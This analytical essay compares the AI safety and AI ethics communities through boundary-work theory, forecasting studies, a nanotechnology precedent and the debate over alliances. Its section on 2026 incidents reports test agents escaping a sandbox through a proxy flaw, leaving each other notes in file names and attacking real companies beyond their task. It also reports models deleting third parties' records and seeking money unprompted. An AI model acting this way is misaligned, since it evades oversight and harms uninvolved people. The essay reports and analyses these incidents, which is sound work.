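By 2006, people studying the risks of nanotechnology had turned their attention mainly to tiny particles that do nothing by themselves but might be harmful to breathe in, absorb or release into rivers. *Discerning Nanotech's Identity* (2006) describes an inventory of nanotechnology products from that year in which nearly 60 percent were for health and fitness. Chemical companies and environmental groups formed an informal coalition and, according to a joint statement by the American Chemistry Council and others, spent three years urging the government to pay more attention to health and environmental risks.

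One explanation for the change, from Gieryn's theory, is that scientists could study toxicity with ordinary methods and grants, and it did not threaten the whole enterprise as gray goo did. A simpler explanation is that cosmetics containing nanoparticles were on sale and self-copying machines did not exist. The history fits both, and many people in AI ethics would recognize the simpler one as their own argument for starting with systems already in use.

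One attempt to deal with the new risks divided the people worried about them. In June 2005 Chad Holliday, head of the chemical company DuPont, and Fred Krupp, president of the advocacy group Environmental Defense, wrote a joint column in the *Wall Street Journal* calling for broad collaboration. Their organizations became partners less than three months later, according to Environmental Defense and DuPont's *Nano Risk Framework*. They wrote a voluntary procedure for companies to assess a nanomaterial at every stage from development to disposal. Technology Law Source's *Environmental Defense not green enough according to new coalition* (2007) commended the draft for being inclusive and addressing immediate risks.

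The Civil Society-Labor Coalition's *An Open Letter to the International Nanotechnology Community at Large* (2007), published on April 12, rejected the framework outright and called it a public relations campaign. The coalition's 20 unions and campaign groups included the United Steelworkers, Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, according to Gale, in *Labor/environmental coalition rejects nanotechnology treatise*. They regarded voluntary schemes as delaying tactics and accused "industry and its allies" of usurping the public's role in government oversight. They had stayed out of the drafting because they feared that taking part, even as skeptics, would make the result look legitimate.

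The coalition was separating people who could speak for the public from people who could not, rather than scientists from non-scientists, and it put Environmental Defense, one of the country's best-known environmental groups, in the second group. Yet the two sides agreed about much of the danger. Environmental Defense also wanted the government to review nanomaterials before companies made them, and in *EPA's Actions on Health Risks of Nanomaterials Called "Too Little, Too Late"* it criticized the Environmental Protection Agency for ignoring what was new about them. The two sides disagreed about whether a voluntary scheme would lead to regulation or postpone it, and about who had the right to write one.

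The partners published the final version that June anyway. A year later the Environmental Defense Fund (2008) counted more than 3,000 downloads from nearly 100 countries, though downloads are weak evidence of how many companies followed the procedure. An AI safety group that wrote a voluntary standard with a large AI company could expect similar objections, including from people who share its fears.

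### "Not science" and "not technical"

In AI, boundary-work goes in both directions. Critics often say that AI safety is not science. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) transcribes a podcast in which Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society described the worldview behind much of the field as "an anti-human ideology that's ungrounded in science". Shazeda Ahmed, who studies AI safety as a community, said on the Overthink episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that many researchers consider AI safety work pseudo-scientific fearmongering. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Transformer that until recently most academics in computer science dismissed alignment research as "very fringe". Tyndall defined science by contrast with religion, and Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, drew a similar contrast when she compared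 these academics' suspicion to what people feel toward someone recruiting for a religion.

Critics of AI ethics usually charge that it is not technical. This charge is harder to document because people make it by leaving ethics work out of their descriptions of AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that AI safety researchers tend to define their field by catastrophic risks from future systems or treat it as a branch of safety engineering. Most work on discrimination or labor falls outside both descriptions. Donors can draw the same line. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* finds that donors concerned with extreme AI risks favor technical problems, such as making a model's workings understandable, over social ones.

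Researchers who write about power in the AI industry also report trouble getting published. In 2024, Metcalf and Jenna Burrell, also of Data & Society, edited a journal issue made up largely of papers that had not been accepted elsewhere. They asked the authors for the reviews they had received earlier. Metcalf said on Hendrix's podcast that many reviewers had objected to naming power at all, or had found the papers too negative about the computing community or too quick to generalize about it.

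Gieryn's theory would predict those complaints, but the editors sympathized with the rejected papers they were describing, and some papers do generalize too quickly. The reviewers worked for computing venues, including interdisciplinary ones, and nothing suggests that they belonged to the AI safety community. AI safety and AI ethics researchers have both had trouble with the same gatekeepers in mainstream computer science.

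Some people in AI ethics want to broaden what counts as AI safety. *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in 2023, argued that the technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate and that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it, could limit the dangers of advanced AI. It also noted that large companies were cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current systems while reportedly investing heavily in AI safety. This is a substantive argument about what makes technology safe. Accepting it would also give social scientists authority over a subject that engineers had claimed, so it is a case of expansion in Gieryn's sense.

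### How AI safety built its own field

Combe could not get a lecture hall, but people in AI safety set up the equivalent of their own when universities gave them little attention. As recently as 2021, *AI Development for the Public Interest* described AI safety as a nascent community that had no independent conference and met at workshops attached to larger AI events.

Ahmed and four colleagues began studying this community in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into it through a charity called the FTX Future Fund. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in 2024, they argue that the community's recruiting and research sustain each other.

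Recruitment often starts when a student reads books such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The student then joins a campus group, and later a web forum, and gets career advice from 80,000 Hours, which has roots in effective altruism. 80,000 Hours recommends working on problems that are important, solvable and neglected, and for years it presented AI safety as more neglected than AI ethics. A student who takes the advice may end up at an AI company while still reading and posting on the forums.

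Forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive make the work seem urgent. Researchers on the forums then build quickly on one another's posts. Ahmed told Overthink that the community also has its own philanthropies, think tanks and polling organizations, which supply reporters and policymakers with figures on public fear of AI.

The last part of the system is prize competitions, which pay newcomers to work on questions the community has chosen. During the study, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving offered prizes of up to $50,000 for essays that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Schukraft (2023) reported 135 entries. The contest is an awkward example of a closed community because the foundation was asking for disagreement, though it also chose the questions and the winners.

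People in AI safety describe much of this openly. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a Coefficient Giving staff member explains that the team tries to get more talented people working to prevent global catastrophes, and that it has funded training programs, events, university groups and 80,000 Hours. Ahmed found less openness elsewhere. She told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum posts advising people to play down a project's connection to effective altruism. Some computer science professors had taken money from the FTX fund to get out of teaching for a term, and thought of it as just another grant.

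Private donors gave AI safety researchers a way around the universities, and acceptance followed. Saphra told Transformer that safety is now a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students. Gieryn's paper has no good equivalent to these donors. The anatomists he describes could exclude Combe because they and their allies controlled the lecture halls and professorships. Drexler had a small institute and a following, but far less money than the AI safety researchers, and the chemists kept him out.

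The study has limits as evidence for the contest view. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine AI ethics in depth, so they cannot show that AI safety's methods are unusual. AI ethics also has its own conferences, funders and required reading. The study appeared in the issue that Metcalf and Burrell edited, among papers critical of the AI industry and of the ideas behind AI safety. A study of how one community gained authority can also be used to challenge that authority, though this doesn't make its findings wrong. Ahmed herself described most of her interviewees as very earnest.

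### What would count against this view

A chemist who fears losing a grant can still be right about chemistry. Boundary-work explains how people argue and why they choose one description over another, but it cannot settle whether AI systems will escape human control or whether present harms deserve more attention. The nanotechnology establishment dismissed people who feared runaway machines, while people with similar fears about AI won money and influence. Their success or failure in winning support is not evidence of whether the machines are dangerous.

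"Not science" may also be a fair criticism. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. The sample was small and coded by one person, and the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28%, but even that would be low for research meant to rule out catastrophe. Navaie proposes stricter standards of evidence because alignment researchers have to show that a system will not do something, which is harder than showing that it can. The complaint about replication would be equally valid if it came from a critic who wanted AI safety's funding.

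The contest view is also too easy to apply. It can explain AI safety researchers ignoring discrimination as monopolizing authority, and the same researchers taking it up as expanding into someone else's field. To be worth testing, the view has to rule something out, most obviously a quarrel that continues unchanged after both sides have similar funding and standing. The dispute over AI can't yet provide that test, because AI safety still has much richer donors.

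The conservation dispute counts somewhat against this view, because Soulé and Kareiva fought bitterly even though both had standing. But it is weaker evidence because Soulé made a point of listing the foundations that supported the other side, which suggests that funding was part of the dispute.

The timing of the AI dispute is only limited evidence for the contest view. It fits that view that the dispute became much louder in early 2023, just after ChatGPT had brought money and public attention to AI. But AI systems had also become more capable and more widely used, which gave both communities new reasons to be alarmed.

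People sometimes act against their interests, too. Gebru kept her name on the Parrots paper and lost her job over it. She arguably gained a reputation by doing so, but if we treat every sacrifice as a bid for reputation, no behavior could be evidence against the view.

A better test would follow researchers who change funders or employers. If their opinions about the danger change soon afterward, money and position probably explain much of the split. The disagreement is mainly about AI if researchers keep their opinions through several moves, and if those who expect AI to develop goals of its own are consistently on the same side, regardless of who employs or funds them.

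## Second view: the split is a disagreement about what the danger is

AI safety and AI ethics researchers may simply expect different things to go wrong. If so, equal grants and equal standing would not end their dispute, because they would still disagree about the dangers of AI.

### Why AI safety researchers want to act early

The argument for AI safety rests on two ideas that Nick Bostrom made systematic. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) sets out both. The orthogonality thesis is that a system's intelligence doesn't determine its goals, so a very capable system could pursue almost anything. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps. A machine will do better at making paperclips or proving a theorem if it has more resources and nobody switches it off, so a sufficiently capable machine could destroy people on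 the way to its goal without malice.

The philosopher Toby Ord describes an existential catastrophe as "the decisive moment of human history". Nobody could learn from such a failure and try again, so researchers have to solve the problem before the harm occurs. NPR's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* reports that some researchers think the machine learning methods behind today's AI have made it harder to get a system to pursue the goals people intend, a problem known as alignment. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks time is running out.

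These fears explain some of the topics that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found almost only in safety papers, such as agents that improve themselves, agents that collude, and models whose written reasoning doesn't reflect how they reached an answer. Only safety papers described what the world might be like once AI is as capable as people.

### Why AI ethics researchers start with the present

AI ethics researchers start with people AI has already harmed. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics papers were mostly alone in studying software that manages workers, data that companies collect without consent, and automated decisions that people can't appeal. These harms fall mainly on people with little power. A job applicant rejected by a program may never learn that a program was involved, and a welfare recipient can't apply to a different government instead.

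On this view, the danger comes from institutions as much as from models. Better software would not have made Robodebt, the Australian welfare scheme, lawful. Ethics researchers therefore propose remedies that change who makes decisions, such as involving affected people in designing a system. These methods are almost entirely absent from safety papers. Many ethics researchers also think that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but people could accept or reject that claim about attention whatever they think of the dangers.

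### Forecasts, moral weight and evidence

Suppose a large employer uses an AI agent to fill its vacancies. The agent ranks applicants, writes to them, and can open personnel records. An ethics researcher and a safety researcher both object, but they could disagree with each other about three things.

They may have different forecasts. The ethics researcher expects the agent in five years to be a cheaper, more common version of today's, which will turn away more people unfairly. The safety researcher expects a far more capable agent that might hide its mistakes from managers or take access nobody gave it. If they agreed on what the agent would be able to do, they would probably agree on many precautions.

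They may also weigh people's interests differently. According to Prospect, the philosopher William MacAskill thinks that even a small chance of AI destroying the people of the distant future would make preventing it as high a priority as fighting climate change. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres regard the family of ideas behind this view as deeply problematic. The ethics researcher might say that this year's applicants should not have to wait for help because of people who may never exist.

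A person can worry about extinction without caring about the distant future. About eight billion people are alive now. If someone gives everyone's death a one-in-a-thousand chance this century, the expected loss is eight million lives, even ignoring all later generations. Counting future people makes a large difference only when the chance is much smaller than that. The remaining moral disagreement is about whether to add up harms at all. A job applicant whom an employer has treated unfairly has a complaint against that employer, and pointing to a larger risk elsewhere doesn't answer that complaint.

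The third disagreement is about evidence. The ethics researcher can take the employer's records and compare how often the agent turned down men and women. The safety researcher is worried about something that no employer's records contain, and has to rely on theory and laboratory tests. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, rejects the idea that policymakers can label some risks "speculative" and give them low priority, or put off preparing until a risk is immediate. That position makes sense if the harm is irreversible, since there might be no chance to respond after the first documented case. But theory alone can support a great many fears, and governments can't prepare for all of them.

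An example in *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's research center CSET, helps explain how careful people can reach such different numbers. A die has a star on one side, two blank sides, and three sides you can't see. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, 1/6 is a reasonable answer, because you know of only one star. If they ask whether a star could come up, 4/6 is reasonable, because four sides might have one. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from this kind of ignorance rather than from chance. People who focus on documented harm are closer to the first answer, and people who focus on harm that nobody has ruled out are closer to the second.

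### Catastrophe by accumulation

Kasirzadeh tries to bring the two pictures together by arguing that social harms could together become existential. People usually treat existential and social risks as separate categories. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, for example, said in 2023 that Gebru's concerns were not "existentially serious".

The *decisive* hypothesis is that the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, that causes extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. The *accumulative* hypothesis is that smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until some trigger causes an equally permanent collapse. A small disturbance spreads through connected systems, feedback amplifies it, and past some threshold the whole system changes suddenly. Climate change is similar in that no single emission matters much.

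Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040 called the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. Fabricated media have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A healthy society might cope with any one of these problems, but this society faces all of them and is too weak to absorb another shock.

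This gives safety researchers a reason to care about the hiring agent even if it never becomes more capable, because millions of unfair rejections could add to unemployment and distrust. It also removes much of the disagreement over forecasts, since the scenario doesn't require superintelligence. Shiri Dori-Hacohen similarly argues that present-day AI could worsen existential risks.

The disagreement over evidence remains. The accumulative hypothesis also depends on a long chain of steps, and Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. AI ethics researchers may also object that this reconciliation makes present harms important for what they might lead to. A biased hiring system wrongs the people it rejects even if civilization is never in danger. Discrimination has its own entry in Kasirzadeh's list of social risks but no letter in MISTER, although "rights infringement" may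 cover part of it.

### Two attempts to find the disagreement

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about existential risk. In the spring of 2023, 22 participants read, argued and made forecasts for eight weeks. Eleven were worried about AI and came recommended by staff at Coefficient Giving, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. The other eleven were skeptics, nine of them "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events.

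At the start, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the median skeptic put it at 0.10%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Misunderstanding probably did not cause the gap, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. The groups also largely agreed about capability, with both giving about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

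The two groups disagreed about how soon AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The skeptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40% chance of some very bad outcome from AI, including a large fall in population or well-being, and the skeptics gave 30%.

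Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

In a related 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025, which gave both groups reason to be less confident in their forecasts. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about existential risk, so a skeptic's error about the Olympiad doesn't mean the skeptic is wrong about extinction.

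A second attempt began at a workshop in July 2025. An author of *AI 2027* and Sayash Kapoor, who had criticized the 2023 pause letter, were among those who spent two days there looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future. They found none. That November, three authors of *AI 2027* published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and the researcher Nicholas Carlini. *AI as Normal Technology* is Kapoor and Narayanan's essay arguing that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did.

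The six agreed that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that no current system should control anything critical by itself. They wanted independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers. They still disagreed about the longer term. The *AI 2027* authors' median dates for AI that can do virtually everything people can ranged from 2030 to 2035, while Kapoor and Narayanan expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

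In both exercises, most of the disagreement was about a period more than a few years but less than a few centuries away, for which nobody has much evidence. The exercises are less informative about AI ethics, because the skeptics of 2023 were mostly professional-grade forecasters and none of the eleven points of agreement in 2025 deals with discrimination. Many ethics researchers would dispute the tenth point, that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good.

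### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in search of the answers to the test. *Models Don't Go Rogue*, an essay by the critic Eryk Salvaggio in Cybernetic Forests, reconstructs what happened from reports by OpenAI and METR. The test consisted of 898 hacking puzzles, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and OpenAI had turned off the models' safety mechanisms. The agents had no direct internet access but could request software through a program that did, and they exploited a flaw in that program to get out. They left notes for one another in the names of files and folders. One agent recorded that attacking outside systems went beyond the task, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

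People interpreted the incident much as their earlier views would predict. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, called it a turning point, the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* listed it as documented evidence of loss of control. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, instead blamed the company for neglecting basic engineering, and thought that talk of autonomous models helped OpenAI escape responsibility. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports Gebru's complaint that the press was discussing "rogue" models when it should have been discussing what OpenAI did.

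These readings are compatible. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, by a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, argues that companies are responsible for their models but don't fully control them. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Combs that if a chemical had eaten through its container and spilled into a town, people would demand accountability from the manufacturer. The institute wrote the pause letter, yet on accountability it wanted much the same thing as one of the letter's best-known critics.

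Four incidents at Anthropic offer a better test of whether bad engineering is the whole explanation. Claude models attacked real systems during hacking exercises after a misconfiguration gave them internet access, though their instructions said they had none. In July, Anthropic described the three cases it then knew about as closer to operational failures, in which the models had taken the real internet for a simulation. By September it had changed its view. Researchers had rerun one case, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, making it clearer each time that the systems were real. The model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, assuming the exercise allowed it.

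Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also believes that properly isolating the test environments would have prevented all of this. Khlaaf's point about engineering therefore holds, but it can't explain why these models used their accidental internet access as they did. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which made the models and has since given METR access for an independent investigation.

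The incidents matter most for the disagreement over forecasts. In 2023, Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* described one camp as worried about "far-future risks that sound like science fiction". Since then, AI agents have left a test environment and broken into companies. Even the common-ground authors had agreed that AI "won't be capable of operating autonomously for long periods" until it could match top humans. But Claude worked alone for 10 to 34 hours in each of Anthropic's runs.

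There is also some support for instrumental convergence. Mythos 5 needed an email address to upload its package, and getting one required a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number, though nobody had told it to get money. This is weaker evidence than the same behavior from a paperclip machine would be, because Mythos 5 had been assigned to hack something.

Anyone who wanted real-world demonstrations, as the skeptics of 2023 did, should now be more worried. It is hard to say how much more, because the skeptics' crux was about an AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown, which is different from breaking into a server. The incidents don't affect how to weigh present people against future ones, but they give AI ethics researchers another documented harm to study, since Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records belonging to people who had no part in the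 test.

Extinction from AI is still a forecast, and would probably require agents that pursued their own aims, hid them, and gained power that people could not take back. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four cases and no attempt to evade oversight. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5, though Anthropic questions how well such simulations predict how models behave outside them.

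## Third view: the two communities should not ally

Some critics of the AI industry think people in AI ethics should refuse to work with people in AI safety, even when both want to restrain the same companies. Their usual example is Senator Bernie Sanders. When Sanders warned in the *Guardian* that a superintelligent AI might take control from humans, a newsletter run by Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom*, in which Muldowney (2025) accused him of giving boosters a platform. Sanders later hosted a panel that included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) called the panel part of a "descent into doomerism". That August, Bender (2026) recommended abandoning an "untenable, uncomfortable middle ground" and firmly resisting AI.

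The critics object to Sanders's reasons and his allies, even though he is no supporter of the industry. In September 2026, he and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced research until the country had strict safety rules.

People who refuse an alliance tend to conflate three claims: that the risk of extinction is not real, that the people warning about it have compromised motives, and that joining them would be unwise even if the risk were real. Each can be true without the others. For example, people who profit from warning about a danger may still be right about it, and an alliance with them may be unwise even if they are honest.

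### Extinction as advertising

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on a technology's hype and adds to it. Richard Seymour applies the idea to AI in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). A machine that could kill everyone must be extraordinarily powerful, so it seems to deserve extraordinary investment. The danger also gives researchers a reason to keep building, because someone less careful might otherwise build it first. Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) repeats Bender's shorter version of the argument, that when companies say "AI", they mean "venture capitalists, please give us money".

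In 2015, Timnit Gebru asked Elon Musk whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk, and he answered that climate change would not kill every human but AI could. Gebru told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that warnings like Musk's are a coded way of saying AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were making this point more loudly because they were preparing to go public and wanted defense contracts.

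Exaggeration can also do harm directly. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic argues that overstating AI's abilities has encouraged its use in war and health care before it is ready, and has made people unfamiliar with the technology more likely to accept its mistakes. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, adds that exaggeration draws attention away from data centers and weapons. Experimenters have tried to test this separate claim.

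In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, the journalist Leigh Phillips (2026) accepts that companies exaggerate, but points out that the moral of "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" is not that there are no wolves. Many of the people asking for precautions do not sell AI. Phillips mentions independent academics and Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned about risks to the infrastructure of banks. Bailey's warning supports the modest claim that advanced AI is dangerous, but has little bearing on whether it could cause extinction.

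Others did work for the companies and gave up lucrative careers there, which they are unlikely to have done just to advertise a former employer's product. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives". He added that this was "not a marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed there, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. According to Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), two more researchers, one at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind, then announced that they were leaving for METR.

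These departures are good evidence against deliberate lying but weaker evidence against Seymour's view. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, and a sincere belief can serve a company at least as well as a lie. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) goes further and argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it.

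Almost anything can confirm the advertising theory. Gebru told Duran that the companies had talked about doom as their share sales approached, and also that they were now using doom as an excuse not to sell. She may be right both times, but then neither a sale nor a cancelled sale could be evidence against the theory. The warnings have also led two members of Congress to propose banning the product, which no advertiser would want.

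### Rules written by the companies

Gebru's other main charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives including Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. Two days later, in an interview in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), Gebru accused the companies of lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody would hold them "liable through existing laws".

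Talk of catastrophe might help AI companies. If AI is a danger unlike any other, ordinary law on faulty products looks inadequate, and the government needs a new scheme. Few people outside the companies know the most advanced models well, so officials ask the companies to help design it. A company whose model has done damage can also describe this as a loss of control rather than negligence. Heidy Khlaaf complained that OpenAI did this after the Hugging Face break-in.

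The White House standards fit the charge that companies want weak rules, but it is less clear that fear of extinction produced them. In remarks broadcast on Goodman's program, Trump called the executives brilliant and promised to keep the American lead. A president with those priorities might have settled for voluntary standards even if no one had warned of extinction.

Capture also describes the companies better than it describes the campaigners. The 2023 pause letter called for holding companies liable for harm, which Gebru also wants. Sanders and Casar propose a ban, which an executive hoping for lenient rules would not request.

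LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* argues that the harm comes from the premise behind a demand, not the demand itself. Sanders and Eliezer Yudkowsky both support a moratorium on building data centers, and the article suggests that Sanders sees a possible "alliance of convenience". But politicians who warn of an imminent transformation have accepted the industry's own story, however much they distrust the industry. They may then prepare for runaway machines and miss a crisis caused by people overestimating AI. AlgorithmWatch similarly worries that once people treat superintelligence as inevitable, it becomes a more urgent question than democratic governance or corporate accountability.

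The strength of this objection depends on whether allies must adopt each other's premises. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* leaves open whether AI could cause extinction. It argues that AI risks many kinds of catastrophe either way, and that private companies should not have so much power over the future. Someone could sign a joint statement on those grounds without repeating any of the industry's claims about itself.

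### The ideology critique

Some critics object to an alliance on moral grounds, as Gebru and Torres do in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. At an event recorded in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Émile Torres said that the same people, such as Nick Bostrom, kept turning up in several of these movements, and that spelling out every connection had become unmanageable.

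In the paper, Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can test a system built for a particular job because the job determines what counts as failure. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do nearly anything people can, has no defined job, so nobody can properly test whether it is safe. Gebru and Torres then ask why so many researchers assume they should build AGI. They trace the goal to ideals rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, the movement to "improve" humanity by controlling who had children. In their view, the eugenicists' racism, sexism and ableism are still widespread among people trying to build AGI. They argue that the resulting systems harm marginalized groups and centralize power, while the builders use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability. They urge researchers to work on systems for defined tasks instead.

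A reader who accepts all this cannot treat AI safety as just a related field with different priorities. For that reader, signing a joint letter would lend respectability to a tradition that ranked human lives.

But the origins of an idea don't determine whether it is true. A person can fear extinction without holding any of the seven views, just because they don't want to die. Globaia, in a guide to the paper, cautions that not everyone associated with the seven movements believes everything in the bundle, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to it. Silva's finding that AI safety papers almost never mention race is evidence of neglect, which can have many causes besides eugenics.

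Gebru and Torres also attack the push to build AGI, which many people in AI safety want to stop. They claim that nobody can test such a system adequately, and safety researchers have a similar fear. That fear has some basis, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The critique applies much more to someone who fears superintelligence but helps a company build it than to someone campaigning for a ban.

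### Why AI safety might keep its distance

AI safety researchers could have their own reason to refuse an alliance, because a narrow message is easier for very different people to support. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of Garrison Lovely's book *Obsolete*, describes how the politics of AI has put Elon Musk on the same side as the Service Employees International Union, and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon on the same side as Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. People with such different politics may agree that nobody should build a machine that escapes human control. If the same campaign also opposed biased policing software and emissions from data centers, some of them would probably leave.

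According to the review, Lovely thinks present harms and possible catastrophes have the same causes: competition, concentrated power and a lack of accountability. If so, a broader campaign need not be vaguer. For example, a liability law could cover both a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide and an agent that hacks a company. A broader campaign might also bring in unions. Phillips wants them to confront the dangers of AI alongside government regulators.

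Safety researchers might also worry about becoming identified with one party. Racial justice, a central cause in AI ethics, has more support among Democrats, and a safety law may need Republican votes. Coxon's reception suggests the worry is reasonable. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, Marcus (2026) disputes Coxon's forecast but reports that people apparently on the right, without real evidence, called Coxon a Democratic operative. The Daily Wire's *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria* (2026) describes him as a "random guy" who wanted the government to regulate AI.

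Yet Coxon warned about superintelligence without adding progressive causes, and this narrow focus didn't protect him. Democrats haven't adopted the issue as their own either. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* finds Sanders out of step with his own side in Congress, and argues that people who dislike AI can do nothing about it if they ignore it.

Engineers would object on more practical grounds that a joint agenda could commit a safety team to demands it has no obvious way to meet. They can test whether a hiring agent opens personnel records without permission, and can stop it from doing so, but they cannot write a test for whether job applicants should have a say in the decision to use the agent.

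An ethics researcher could reply that the demand is addressed to employers and legislators. Engineers can also measure much of what AI ethics asks for, such as whether the agent rejects women more often than men. AI safety's central demand, that a system pursue the goals people intend, is not an engineering specification either. Gebru and Torres, who want systems built for defined tasks, are arguably asking for more conventional engineering than alignment researchers.

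Governments may still find a narrow agenda easier to support. Phillips notes that the UK's AI Security Institute has shifted its evaluations from ethical concerns to cyberwarfare and catastrophic risks. A safety researcher might count that as a success for a narrow agenda, but an ethics researcher might see it as a reason never to trust an alliance, because the institute dropped the ethical concerns.

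### What evidence could settle

Evidence bears most directly on whether the risk is real, though part of that dispute is about words. Seymour argues that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. Researchers attribute goals to a model because doing so helps predict its behavior, but he thinks they then slip into treating those goals as real causes. The warning is fair, but a security engineer mainly needs the prediction. When Claude Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, someone who thought of it as pursuing a goal would have been less surprised than someone who thought of it as being like a thermostat.

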